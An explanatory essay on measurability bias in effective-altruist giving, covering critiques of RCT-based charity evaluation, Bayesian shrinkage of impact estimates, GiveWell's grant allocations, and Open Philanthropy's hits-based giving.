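# Measurability bias: the charge that evidence-driven giving favours what is easy to measure

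## The charge that measurable programmes crowd out better ones

GiveWell is a charity evaluator whose staff read the research on health and anti-poverty programmes in poor countries, estimate how much good each programme does per dollar, and publish a short list of charities they recommend to donors. The New Atlantis article *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* reports that, by GiveWell's own count, it has directed more than $1 billion to causes such as mosquito nets, anti-malarial drugs, vitamin A supplements and vaccinations, and saved an estimated 215,000 lives. GiveWell belongs to a wider movement, effective altruism. In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel describes the movement's followers as people who try to do as much good as possible, typically by giving a fixed share of their income to the best-performing aid organisations,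 and who trust scientific analysis and careful reasoning to find them. Evidence-driven giving means choosing charities by studies of their effects and estimates of the good they do per dollar.

These donors most prize the randomised controlled trial, or RCT. Researchers choose at random which people or villages receive a programme, and later compare their average results with those of the rest. Since chance alone formed the two groups, they should not differ systematically in wealth, health or motivation, so if malaria falls only in the villages given bed nets, the nets are the likely reason. This isn't certain, because an RCT gives the right answer on average over many repetitions, and any single trial can be wrong. Martin Ravallion, a former research director at the World Bank, gives an example in *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?* (2020). Danish researchers split 860 elderly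 people at random into two groups and did nothing to either for 18 months. The death rates of the two groups still differed, by a margin that chance would produce about three times in a thousand.

Critics of evidence-driven giving like to compare it to the drunk in a joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. *In defense of the streetlight effect*, a 2011 GiveWell post by co-founder Holden Karnofsky replying to Ravallion, describes the equivalent in aid as running and studying the programmes that are easiest to evaluate instead of those most likely to do good. A more exact name for this fault is measurability bias, which means favouring an option because its effects are easy to measure, beyond what the better evidence justifies. A donor who prefers a well-studied programme because of what the study found is not making this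 mistake.

Critics tend to conflate three claims: that economists study only what they can test in a trial, that donors fund only what economists have studied, and that donors comparing programmes count only the effects that have been quantified. Any of these could be true while the other two are false, and they call for different remedies.

### Roads, dams and the trials nobody can run

Ravallion made the claim about research in 2011, in *Are we really assessing development impact?*, a guest post on a World Bank blog. The favoured methods suit programmes that some people receive and others do not, with little spillover between them. Nobody is likely to randomise road building on any reasonable scale, or dams, public-sector reform, or trade and industrial policy, yet governments and aid agencies pursue all of these in the name of development. The programmes that get a trial are therefore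 an unrepresentative sample of development work. Ravallion had also heard of analysts turning down evaluations because they could not randomise, and thought that projects with slow effects were evaluated too little as well. In the 2020 paper Ravallion adds that governments often see a political risk in experiments, which pushes researchers towards small non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The resulting estimate can be very clean, but it may not apply elsewhere because nobody chose the place for being typical.

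There are numbers to set beside this. Slides by Marie Gaarder for the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which catalogues such studies, compare each sector's share of aid with its share of impact evaluations. Some of the rows:

| Sector | Share of aid, 2008–2017 | Share of impact evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Government and civil society | 16.2% | 4.5% |
| Transport and storage | 10.5% | 0.8% |
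| Energy | 8.5% | 1.4% |
| Education | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| Population and reproductive health | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Health | 7.1% | 25.3% |

Transport and energy together received 19% of the aid but were the subject of about 2% of the studies. The figures cover impact evaluations of every kind, so they probably understate how heavily RCTs concentrate on health. Health was still the most studied sector among the 322 studies that 3ie (2025) added to its database in the first three months of that year.

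It is less clear whether trials caused the gap. David McKenzie, another World Bank economist, replied to Ravallion in *In defense of single project evaluations*, a post on the blog Development Impact. McKenzie granted that the sample was skewed but could not recall a body of sensible studies of roads or electricity that economists had since stopped producing. As far as McKenzie could see, economists had instead cut back on work like cross-country growth regressions and descriptive papers on household surveys. If that is right, trials added to knowledge about health without displacing research on roads.

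The dispute continued in June 2026, when Todd Moss, a development policy analyst, complained in *More evidence won't save development* that RCTs had taken over development economics and become "nearly a cult". Dean Karlan, formerly chief economist of the American aid agency USAID, replied in *More evidence won't save development, but it will help the poor* that RCTs made up only about a quarter of published papers in the field from 2021 to 2025. Ravallion puts the share of impact evaluations since 2000 that used randomisation at about 60%. Both figures can be right because many papers in the field don't evaluate a programme. Karlan also thinks RCTs can be used more widely than critics suppose. No government can electrify every town at once, so it could choose the order by lottery, and researchers could compare the early towns with the late ones. This works for effects that appear before the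 last town gets power. It is hard to see how a national trade policy could be tested in a similar way.

### From skewed evidence to skewed giving

A lack of research on a sector does not necessarily lead to a lack of funding. According to Gaarder's figures, aid agencies put a tenth of their money into transport with almost no impact evaluations to go on. Most aid is given without waiting for trials. The danger Ravallion describes affects funding only where donors make good studies a condition of giving, or take advice from people who do. The economist Chris Blattman, who applied the lamp-post image to Ravallion's argument, thought this was already happening. He said that advice follows the evaluations economists have done, "and big donors listen". On whether this was better than having no lamp post, his answer was "Probably. Maybe. But not assuredly."

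Gabriel calls the resulting fault "observational bias" and describes how sensible assessors might fall into it. They may reasonably begin with public health, where good information makes it easier to tell excellent programmes from poor ones, but become so absorbed that they keep putting off the areas they know less about. They may also get used to a standard of proof that other fields cannot meet, and then assume that a programme without a trial has little merit. National advocacy campaigns and slow, country-wide projects lose grants as a result, and can also lose their reputations if the public takes the lack of a recommendation as a negative judgement.

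Gabriel's evidence is that all but one of the charities then recommended by GiveWell and its sister organisation Giving What We Can treated neglected tropical diseases, a field with many RCTs. This is only weak evidence of bias, because a fair evaluator would also produce a list dominated by one sort of programme if those programmes were the best available.

Even if researchers studied a perfectly representative sample of development projects, using whatever method suited each, a donor who accepted only RCTs would still reject most of the evidence. Donors can choose to accept useful evidence from other methods, such as natural experiments, in which events happen to supply a comparison without anyone assigning people to groups. Gabriel mentions that Open Philanthropy, a large funder that grew out of GiveWell and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, had used natural experiments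 to conclude that campaigning for prison reform in the United States was cost-effective.

In 2015 the journalist Pascal-Emmanuel Gobry brought the streetlight charge to a general audience with *Can Effective Altruism really change the world?*, published in The Week. He wrote that effective altruism mostly amounts to bed nets because it measures "what is immediately and visibly measurable", and credited the point about measurement to the writer and statistician Leah Libresco. One of his counter-examples is International Justice Mission, a Christian charity that works with local communities to make institutions such as police departments less corrupt. Its founder, Gary Haugen, argues that this kind of work has to come before other progress in poor countries. Gobry concedes that Haugen may be wrong, but argues that nobody would ever find out if everyone gave as effective altruists do. His other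 example is medical research, which he believes has saved more lives than anything else in the past century, even though a single donation to it probably changes nothing.

Police reform is a better example than medical research. A donor could use the average past return on medical research spending to judge the next gift, but police reform has no comparable record. However, Gobry doesn't estimate what International Justice Mission achieves, and only bets that effective altruists would score it badly. The article's conclusion is also milder than its argument. Gobry concludes that since nobody knows how to improve the world, people should try many approaches, and that effective altruism is a fine one to include. GiveWell could accept that without changing where it directs money.

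### Effects without a number

Gabriel has a separate objection, "quantification bias", that would apply even if every programme had been through a trial. The objection is to the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which measures early death and years of illness on one scale so that a donor can compare a malaria programme with an HIV programme. Gabriel imagines a donor choosing between two national plans against HIV. One spends everything on condoms, while the other spends 90% on condoms and 10% on antiretrovirals, which treat people who already have the virus. The first plan saves more lives because condoms prevent so many infections, and Gabriel says effective altruists will tend to choose it.

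Most governments and populations facing the epidemic have refused to leave the sick untreated. Gabriel thinks they had a reason that the DALY leaves out, which is that it may be better to live in a society where a person who falls ill can hope for medicine than in one that treats as many people as possible. Hope makes people's lives go better and helps them tackle their problems when they might otherwise give up.

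Researchers can count condoms, pills and infections without difficulty, and donors fund both programmes. The fault lies entirely in how the benefits are added up, which makes it the easiest of the three to fix, at least in principle. Researchers could ask people how much the prospect of treatment is worth to them and include the answer in the total. Gabriel acknowledges that GiveWell had by then distanced itself from the DALY and said that it preferred conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis.

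*Effective altruism's political blind spot* (Clough 2015), a Boston Review article, describes an omission that is harder to repair. RCTs are good at detecting the effects that researchers set out to measure, in the people they set out to help. A trial of bed nets will show whether malaria fell among the people who got them. Clough argues, in passages that Leiter Reports reprinted in *More on “Effective [sic] Altruism”* (2015), that the trial is much less likely to show whether the nets reduced political pressure on the government to build a better malaria programme of its own that would have reached more people.

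An efficient charity can make a poor state-run clinic or school worse by opening its own nearby. The citizens who pay most attention to quality switch to the charity. They were also the most likely to watch over the state service and demand improvements, so once they leave, the pressure drops and the service gets worse for those who still depend on it. Social scientists sometimes call this skimming. A comparison of charity users with a control group would miss this harm unless researchers looked for it.

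Aid could also strengthen the bond between citizens and the state. The development blog Roving Bandit (2015) answered by quoting the researcher Jessica Brass, who writes that many government agencies notice what works for NGOs and copy it, on purpose or not. The blogger offered to match every theoretical case, backed by an anecdote, that aid weakens the bond with an equally good one for the opposite view. Clough has found a real gap in what trials measure, which is a reason to trust the estimate for bed nets less. But nobody knows how large the effect is or whether it is good or bad, so it does not yet justify funding something else.

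### Economic growth as the missing programme

The critics so far have named better uses of the money without saying how much better. Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead, who come from within effective altruism, tried to estimate the difference in *Growth and the case against randomista development* (2020). They criticise what they call randomista development, the practice of recommending only what an RCT can test. They argue that funding research and advocacy for growth-friendly economic policy can often do orders of magnitude more good per dollar than directly funding programmes supported by trials.

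Much of the case comes from the economist Lant Pritchett, who tells a story about it in *Is Your Impact Evaluation Asking Questions That Matter?* (2014), a post for the Center for Global Development. In 2006 Pritchett was in West Bengal with a World Bank team, questioning women about a scheme that financed self-help groups. When the visitors invited questions in return, one woman reasoned that since they came from much richer countries, their women's self-help groups must be much better too. Rich countries did not, of course, get rich through self-help groups. Hillebrandt and Halstead make the same point with a survey of 4,000 people in three Indian states about how people there had escaped poverty. Three of them named help from an NGO, and one named winning the lottery. (The authors grant that people may overlook help they cannot see, such as iodine in their salt.)

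They compare one of the best-tested programmes against poverty, the Graduation approach, with a Ford Foundation grant to ICRIER, an Indian think tank. The Graduation approach gives very poor families training, a productive asset, support with consumption, a savings plan and healthcare. Trials found higher incomes in the third year at five of six sites, and the average return was about $1.60 for each dollar spent. In the Indian case, the country liberalised its economy and its growth accelerated in two steps, which Pritchett estimates were worth $3.6 trillion in extra output. He assumes that Ford gave $36 million and guesses at the grant's influence.

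- On the optimistic guess, the grant raised the chance of an effective think tank by 50%, and the think tank raised the chance of the reforms by 10%. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.1 × $3.6 trillion = $180 billion, or 5,000 times the grant.
- On the pessimistic guess, the figures are 10% and 1%. The expected value is 0.1 × 0.01 × $3.6 trillion = $3.6 billion, or 100 times the grant.

Expected value here means the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The arithmetic is correct, and the conclusion holds even under very pessimistic assumptions. The grant would have matched the Graduation approach even if it had raised the chance of reform by only about 1 in 62,500.

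The argument's weak point is the source of its numbers. The Graduation figure is largely a measured impact, which researchers observed afterwards by comparing participants with a control group. The return on the Ford grant is an estimated impact, based on assumed probabilities. ICRIER was also chosen as the example with hindsight, because India reformed and then grew. A donor choosing in advance would have faced many think tanks in countries that did neither. But on Pritchett's pessimistic guess, Ford could have made about sixty more grants of the same size that achieved nothing and still have tied with the Graduation approach. The argument therefore survives the hindsight objection unless the true chances were much worse than that guess, and nobody has a way to check them.

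Hillebrandt and Halstead quote Blattman as saying that the case for growth advocacy has to rest "partly on faith", because it is hard to connect a growth economist's salary to an improvement in anyone's life forty years later. They reply, with Pritchett, that the governments of China, India, Vietnam and Indonesia changed their policies after reading the evidence, that their economies then grew fast, and that it would be somewhat stubborn to attribute every such case to luck. They also acknowledge failures, including the "lost decades" in Latin America and the depressions in parts of the former Soviet bloc, where governments followed economists' advice and it seemed not to work.

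Their own caveats reduce the headline figure more than their opponents' objections do. The later gains from a growth spurt go to people who are already richer and benefit less from each extra dollar. The huge returns are averages over past work, and they say it "remains to be seen" whether the next dollar would do as well. Under one set of assumptions, their spreadsheet puts the two approaches at a similar order of effectiveness. They ask for an investigation, because they believe about four person-years of research would find growth projects substantially better than GiveWell's recommended charities. They complain that a movement then moving over $150 million a year to trial-backed charities had not published one. That complaint is fair even if the growth projects turn out to disappoint.

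### Evidence from psychology

A preference for numbers is a bias only if people hold it for no good reason. Psychologists can test this by keeping the information the same and changing only whether it appears as a number. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments that did this, with over 23,000 people. In one, 701 people at two campus laboratories and a Chicago storefront decided which of two environmental charities would get a real dollar. The first charity scored higher on accountability and finance, the second on culture and community. Everyone saw both scores for both charities, with one type of score shown as a percentage and the other as a partly filled bar. When the accountability scores were percentages, 56.7% of people chose the first charity, compared with 41.4% when the culture scores were. In a nationally representative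 American sample of 602, the gap was wider, at 56.0% against 25.9%.

Another of the experiments suggests that numbers distort choices when only some qualities have them. Participants chose which of two employees to promote, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay. When both qualities were given in numbers, 27.9% picked the employee more likely to advance, and when both were given in words, 32.7% did, a difference that could be due to chance. The share rose to 44.2% when only advancement was given in numbers and fell to 21.8% when only retention was. Chang and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how easily people can compare figures, and awkward scores such as 51/68 weakened it. The effect was stronger among people who felt at ease with numbers, but actual skill with numbers made no difference.

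An older set of experiments offers the critics less support. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) studied donors' preference for low overheads, the share of a charity's spending that goes on administration. They asked 94 Americans online how much they would hypothetically give. One charity spent $600 of every $1,000 on administration and saved five lives with the rest. The other had lower overheads and saved fewer than half as many. Among people who saw only one charity, the average offer was $254 for the low-overhead charity and $156 for the more effective one. People who saw the two side by side favoured the more effective charity, offering it an average of $310 and the other $102. In a follow-up, people who saw a single charity with 5% overheads gave about as much when it saved two lives as when it saved five.

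The streetlight charge is right that donors rely on whatever is easy to judge. But the easy thing to judge was the overhead ratio, and a comparable measure of impact corrected their choices. GiveWell offers roughly that kind of measure, so a donor who has never heard of it may well be relying on a worse one.

It is hard to generalise from these experiments to a foundation's grants committee. Neither team studied professional grantmakers, and their results point in different directions for them. Grantmakers are presumably comfortable with numbers, and in Chang's national sample people with that comfort showed a stronger bias. Grantmakers also compare charities side by side, which helped Caviola's donors, but Chang's donors saw both options together and still followed the number. No participant in the experiments described here had to choose between a programme with a known effect, such as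 bed nets, and one whose effect nobody had managed to measure, such as police reform.

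## GiveWell's defence of measurable programmes, and where its money goes

GiveWell's staff make that choice all the time, and in 2011 Holden Karnofsky defended choosing the bed nets. *In defense of the streetlight effect*, his reply to Ravallion, draws on his experience as a self-described "customer" of social science. Most of the studies he had read for GiveWell seemed so weak in method that he learned almost nothing from them, and many of the exceptions were randomised trials. Ravallion wanted some central planning of research so that important but awkward subjects would get their share. Karnofsky saw little point in paying researchers to study questions their methods could not answer.

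He also argued that knowledge from easy subjects can help with hard ones. He was not sure that decades of study had produced any useful general knowledge about promoting women's equality in poor countries, whereas researchers had learned a great deal about making cheap, convenient contraceptives. He guessed that the contraceptives had done much more for equality. He suggested that the internet had likewise done more for political engagement in the United States than research on political engagement had. These are good examples of indirect benefits, but they don't support giving only to what donors can measure. Nobody could have run a trial of the internet in advance, so a donor who insisted on one would not have funded its inventors.

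Karnofsky accepted that donors might drift towards programmes they could evaluate. He made an exception for programmes so obviously beneficial that donors should fund them without a study. But if a programme needs an evaluation and cannot have one, he thought it fair to give it less emphasis, even if it might help and the problem is important. In his view, outside donors supplement people's own efforts to solve their problems and are better suited to some problems than to others, so working on the most important problem is not the same as helping as much as possible.

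This led him to change the joke. The drunk has only one set of keys to find, so searching in the wrong place gets him nothing. In aid "there are a lot of keys to be found", both in the light and outside it, so a donor who searches under the streetlight can still find one. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks searching in the light is pointless, but it does not show that the keys there are worth as much as those in the dark, which Hillebrandt and Halstead deny.

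A reader named Eric asked in the comments what should happen if the problem without a tested solution is vastly larger, as climate change or a pandemic might be. Karnofsky agreed that a problem's importance alone could justify acting without an evaluation, but he also agreed with Eric that few things are ten times worse than malaria, AIDS or extreme poverty. He added that GiveWell advised individual donors, who are less well placed than major donors and governments to take big risks. That last point is weaker now, because 39 donors who gave at least $1 million each supplied $360 million of the $496 million that came through GiveWell in 2025, according to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026).

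### How a fair donor can prefer the smaller number

Karnofsky put the argument into mathematical form that August, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was criticising people who multiply a string of rough guesses and give to whichever charity comes out highest. He compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. The website BeerAdvocate handles the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66. By that rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

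This is shrinkage, which means pulling a noisy estimate towards what is typical of its class, and pulling harder the noisier it is. If both the class and the errors follow a bell curve, there is an exact formula. Say that programmes in a class have a typical value *m* and a spread (standard deviation) *s*, and that the estimate for one of them is *x*, with noise *n*. The best guess at its true value is then:

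*m* + (*x* − *m*) × *s*² / (*s*² + *n*²)

The fraction at the end is how much of the gap between the estimate and the typical value a donor should believe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that vitamin programmes and lobbying campaigns both typically do 10 units of good per dollar, with a spread of 10.

- A trial puts one vitamin programme at 30, with noise of 5. The fraction is 100/125, or 0.8, so the best guess is 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26.
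- A rough calculation puts one lobbying campaign at 100, with noise of 30. The fraction is 100/1,000, or 0.1, so the best guess is 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 19.

A donor who picks the vitamins is not biased, although the estimate for lobbying was more than three times as high. If lobbying campaigns varied much more than vitamin programmes, with a spread of 30, the fraction would rise to 0.5, the best guess for lobbying would be 55, and lobbying would win easily. The two programmes tie when the spread for lobbying is about 14. Lobbying would also win, at 28 to 26, if its spread stayed at 10 but its typical value were 20.

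Two donors can therefore agree about every study and still give to different things because they hold different beliefs about lobbying in general, the question on which they have the least data. Karnofsky acknowledges that nobody knows whether a deworming charity should be compared with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities. He relies on intuition instead, and he is sceptical because the more closely GiveWell examines an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it finds. He admits that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe.

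The comments on the post suggest that this was the real disagreement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, wrote that his group already adjusted weak estimates towards the average and presumably started from a different view of what the average was. Another commenter, David Barry, calculated how much the starting point could matter. He assumed that a figure of $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, described a charity at the edge of the top 5% of its class. A typical charity in that class would then save a life for about $260 if the middle 95% span a tenfold range of cost-effectiveness, or about $4,500 if they span a ten-thousandfold range.

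The formula also helps show when caution becomes measurability bias. A donor whose adjusted estimates are 55 for lobbying and 26 for vitamins, but who still chooses vitamins because the evidence on lobbying is thin, has penalised the same uncertainty twice. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* comes close to recommending this. It describes adjusting a probability for uncertainty and then simply acting on the result as unsatisfactory, and favours more hesitation when the reasoning behind an action is weaker. This is defensible if the first adjustment left something out. Shrinkage corrects for random error, so if estimates for lobbying also tend to be optimistic, they need a further cut. But the donor should have some evidence of that optimism and a rough idea of how large the cut should be.

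Donors make a cruder mistake when they leave unmeasured programmes out of the comparison, which in effect scores them at 0. In the example, a lobbying campaign whose value nobody has estimated is still worth 10, because that is typical of lobbying campaigns.

### What measurement is worth

Karnofsky had another reason to prefer well-supported estimates, and it doesn't depend on the formula. If donors gave to whichever charity had the highest estimate, however flimsy, charities would do best by announcing ambitious programmes and disclosing nothing about their progress.

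Animal advocates can make a stronger version of this argument. Charities that serve people can be held to account without measurement by giving power to those people, who know their own interests and can object when a charity fails them. Animals cannot oversee a charity or complain about it, so measurement would matter more in their case. Without it, funders would have little to go on except each other's opinions, and a failing group could survive on its connections. This is a good argument for checking results, but it does not show that the campaigns whose results are easiest to check do the most good. It is also compatible with developing better measures of slow changes, such as growing moral concern for animals.

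People who argue for measurement often add that charities differ a hundredfold in effectiveness, and that a donor without data therefore wastes most of the money. Benjamin Todd examined this claim in *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), written for 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice to people who want to do good. The figure goes back to Ord's 2013 analysis of about 100 health programmes in poor countries, which found that the better of two programmes picked at random was on average 100 times as cost-effective as the other.

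Todd thinks the advantage of using such data is much smaller, for two main reasons. First, luck partly inflated the estimates for the top programmes. In Ord's data, bed nets prevented the loss of 90 years of healthy life per $1,000, while GiveWell's 2022 figures work out at about 6, a fifteenth as many. Some of the drop came from donors using up the best opportunities, but Todd attributes most of it to inaccurate early estimates. Second, a donor who chooses at random will sometimes pick one of the best programmes, so the fair comparison is with the mean programme, which in these data was more than four times as good as the median one.

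After these corrections, Todd guesses that using data to choose within a field multiplies a donor's impact by 3 to 10, provided the field has reasonable data. In a survey of global health experts, the median estimate was that the best charity is about 100 times as effective as the average one, and Todd says it would be reasonable to trust the experts over him. But the experts were asked about the single best charity, and the question did not specify which kind of average it meant.

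The bed net figures also show that a measured programme can have a very noisy estimate. Todd quotes the economist Eva Vivalt, who used past studies of a programme to predict the result of the next one and found that the median prediction missed by 99%. The vitamin example therefore favoured the vitamins by assuming little noise. If their noise were 15 instead of 5, their best guess would fall to 16, below the 19 for lobbying. Todd also expects there to be many mediocre programmes and a few outstanding ones. Among such programmes, a very high estimate shrinks less than the bell-curve formula implies, which makes measurement less of an advantage.

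Todd estimates that including programmes nobody can measure in advance would widen the gap between the best and the average by another 2 to 10 times. He says this is mostly an impression and, by definition, cannot rest on data. Even if he is right, a wider gap helps only donors who can tell which of the unmeasured programmes are good.

### GiveWell's own grants

For its first decade GiveWell concentrated on programmes that researchers could test in an RCT. Cheney (2019), in *GiveWell is exploring giving opportunities that are more difficult to measure*, reported that it was starting to look at government policy as well. It had given $1.3 million to the Center for Pesticide Suicide Prevention, which tries to remove the most hazardous pesticides from small-scale farming. At least one in eight suicides is by swallowing pesticide, and suicides in Sri Lanka fell after bans on the most dangerous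 products. Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's other co-founder, warned that its staff had "yet to demonstrate the ability to make good judgments" with less evidence. GiveWell was relying less on trials, but it could still use measured outcomes such as national suicide statistics.

In 2022 GiveWell separated its safer grants from its riskier ones. Under the criteria in *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option*, a Top Charity programme should have a high likelihood of significant impact rather than a lower likelihood of enormous impact. Riskier grants with a high expected value, such as those for public health advocacy, were better suited to a separate All Grants Fund. GiveWell believes that deworming most likely does little but has a small chance of greatly raising children's later incomes. It removed deworming from the Top Charities because the benefit was not robust, although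 80,000 Hours reports that GiveWell's 2022 model rated it about as cost-effective as bed nets. GiveWell can still fund deworming by other routes, and granted $1.4 million for it in 2025, so the Top Charities list alone may wrongly suggest that GiveWell penalises uncertainty twice.

The balance between the Top Charities and everything else then changed abruptly, as the figures in the *Metrics Report* show. (GiveWell's year runs from February to January.)

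| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top Charities | $302 million (76%) | $125 million (29%) |
| Other programmes | $95 million (24%) | $303 million (71%) |
| Total | $397 million | $427 million |

GiveWell says the shift reflected the specific funding needs of the Top Charities that year, and that its view of their quality had not meaningfully changed. A later grant fits that explanation and suggests that GiveWell has not moved away from programmes that are easy to measure. In 2026 it made its largest grant ever, $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, through the Against Malaria Foundation, which is a Top Charity. The grant is more than twice what all four Top Charities received in 2025.

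In November 2026, GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* recommended that donors choose the All Grants Fund. For the previous three years, GiveWell had let donors choose according to how much certainty they wanted. It again gave a practical reason for the change, that it expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026 and flexibility matters more at that scale. The All Grants Fund can also pay for Top Charity programmes, and GiveWell plans at least $2.5 billion of new malaria funding from 2027 to 2032.

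The grants that make up the 71% are also less adventurous than they might seem. Those listed in the *Metrics Report* add up to about $91 million for malaria, $30 million for vaccination and $35 million for water, together just over half of the $303 million. The largest item by far was $63 million to Malaria Consortium for bed nets, which GiveWell funds as a Top Charity programme when the Against Malaria Foundation supplies them. Another $65 million went to treating malnutrition and providing extra iron.

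These labels are only a rough guide to how measurable a programme is. Counting the people who drink chlorinated water is easy, but estimating how many deaths the chlorine prevents is harder, and GiveWell paid about $200,000 for expert forecasts on that question. A mobile vaccination team can count the children it reaches, but not how many of them would have been vaccinated anyway. Most of the 71% seems to have gone to programmes like these, which have less evidence than the Top Charities but could be studied further.

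The grants that most clearly fit the description of hard-to-measure work were much smaller. About $12 million went to livelihoods programmes, which raise the incomes of very poor people. GiveWell (2026) describes their long-term impact as often more challenging to measure. More than half of that money was for technical help with building bridges in Uganda and Rwanda, which are similar to the roads that Ravallion feared researchers would neglect, but on a smaller scale. Another $4 million went to strengthening health systems. Together, livelihoods and health systems received about 4% of the money GiveWell directed in 2025. Nothing in its list of grants resembles police reform or advocacy for economic growth.

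GiveWell spent more on improving the evidence. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 26* counts 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39 million, made specifically to gather information for later decisions. Grants of this kind have funded a large trial of door-to-door delivery of a cheap diarrhoea treatment in Bauchi, Nigeria. Early results suggest that 3,000 distributors reached about 80% of households with young children and that more families used the treatment. A household survey in six Indian cities asked how much iron-fortified flour people actually ate, and GiveWell used the answers in deciding to renew its support. Funding such research is a good response to the streetlight charge when a programme merely lacks data, but a much weaker one for a reform that happens once in a country and takes decades to show results.

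Other critics think GiveWell already funds work with too little evidence behind it. In April 2025 it and Open Philanthropy recommended grants for technical support units, small teams that help health ministries cope with cuts in American aid. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 4* lists six African countries that would get these units. The unit in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has about three local staff, who help the ministry work out what the cuts have affected and where it can save money, according to GiveWell's *PATH Technical Support Unit (TSU) (April 2025)* (2025). NickLaing (2025), in *Technical Support Units*, a forum post by an admirer of GiveWell, objected that the $6 million in grants did not fit GiveWell's mission and did not have a high expected value. There is little evidence that such units work, and it will be hard to tell afterwards whether these grants helped. NickLaing still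 thought the grant was probably better than 80% of those in global health. GiveWell's own share was about $3.3 million, less than 1% of what it directed that year.

Technical assistance to governments is a bigger part of GiveWell's work than those grants suggest. Since 2019 GiveWell has recommended about $120 million for organisations that help governments run health programmes better, and it has reviewed five of the nine programmes. More people received the health services after the grants, government officials spoke well of the organisations, and GiveWell would make the grants again. It remains "highly uncertain" about this conclusion because it is hard to know what would have happened without the money. Its support for this work shows that it does not count whatever it cannot measure as zero.

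## Hits-based giving at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky also helped to found, funds much of the work that GiveWell leaves out, such as campaigns to change laws. It began inside GiveWell as GiveWell Labs and became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky defended what he called hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few very large successes outweigh the failures. He acknowledged that its principles were very different from GiveWell's, partly because the two organisations served different donors. GiveWell's readers need enough published evidence to trust a recommendation from strangers. Open Philanthropy worked mainly for major philanthropists, who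 have time to question the staff and can act on reasons that are hard to write down. This fits his 2011 remark that individual donors are less well placed to take big risks. The difference in donors explains why a large funder can do without strong evidence, but Karnofsky still had to show that giving without it would do more good.

### The case for expecting failure

Karnofsky compares two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. The expected value is the same, since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, and he considers the grants equally promising. If the true chance of success were 5%, the risky grant would prevent only 250 deaths in expectation, and the safe grant would be twice as good.

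Karnofsky thinks the best grants are often risky, mainly because of the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farming in poor countries. Many people believe this research set off the Green Revolution, which Wikipedia credits with saving over a billion people from starvation. According to one historian, the feminist philanthropist Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky thinks that a portfolio with one such success and many failures would still do a lot of good per dollar.

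Famous successes are a selected sample, because people rarely write about grants that came to nothing. Karnofsky replies in a footnote that the examples don't come from a huge range of possibilities, since each of these donors would probably have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue. This limits how many donors the examples could leave out, but not how many failed projects or issues where every donor failed. A better test would start from a list of donors drawn up at the time and follow all their grants.

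The Green Revolution would still be an enormous hit, however, if the foundation deserved credit for only one in a thousand of those billion lives. Saving a million people with bed nets at $5,000 each would cost $5 billion, which would pay for a lot of failed research. The example is good evidence that enormous hits exist, but it gives much less reason to think that a funder can find the next one.

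Karnofsky also argues that philanthropists are unusually well suited to risky work. They have less money than governments or investors, but they don't need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public, so they can support unproven ideas and wait decades for results. He compares this kind of giving to venture capital, where a few investments produce most of the returns. The comparison is of limited help because a venture investor eventually learns what each company is worth, while a funder of policy research may never learn whether the research changed policy.

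### What replaces strong evidence

Karnofsky thinks a hits-based funder should drop any principle that would have ruled out the biggest successes, most importantly the demand for strong evidence. Good evidence usually takes a long, well-funded effort to produce, so a donor who insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored and paid for. Research and policy work are also hard to test in a way that predicts what the next grant will do. He would also drop the principles that a funder should seek a high chance of success, defer to experts and avoid controversy.

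He also doesn't expect to fully justify each grant in writing, because he feared that staff would anticipate the public write-up and avoid grants whose case was too complicated to summarise. This would resemble measurability bias, but would favour grants that are easy to explain rather than easy to measure. To prevent it, staff argued for grants in internal documents, and other staff prepared the public version after decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

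In place of evidence, staff asked how important a problem was, how neglected it was and how much progress money could buy. They considered the best and worst plausible outcomes of a grant, and found out what other funders supported and why they may have turned a project down. Above all, Open Philanthropy relied on specialists. Karnofsky wanted each field's strategy to rest largely with the best-informed person, because a committee tends to choose grants that are easy to defend but unlikely to be extraordinary.

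Relying on trusted insiders invites favouritism and closed circles, a risk Karnofsky conceded. He said that he shared a house with friends from the effective altruism movement, and that a rule against taking their advice or funding their projects would have excluded some of the people whose opinions he valued most. If a handful of projects account for most of the good a funder does, missing one of them greatly reduces that good. So he preferred to disclose such ties to decision-makers, look for the best counter-arguments and consult staff who had no connection to the grantee.

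By the same reasoning, favouritism does the most damage where exceptional projects matter most, because it biases guesses about which projects are exceptional. In August 2017 the organisation stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with its grantees, which made it harder for outsiders to judge whether the checks worked.

### Bets that are hard to lose, and bets that do harm

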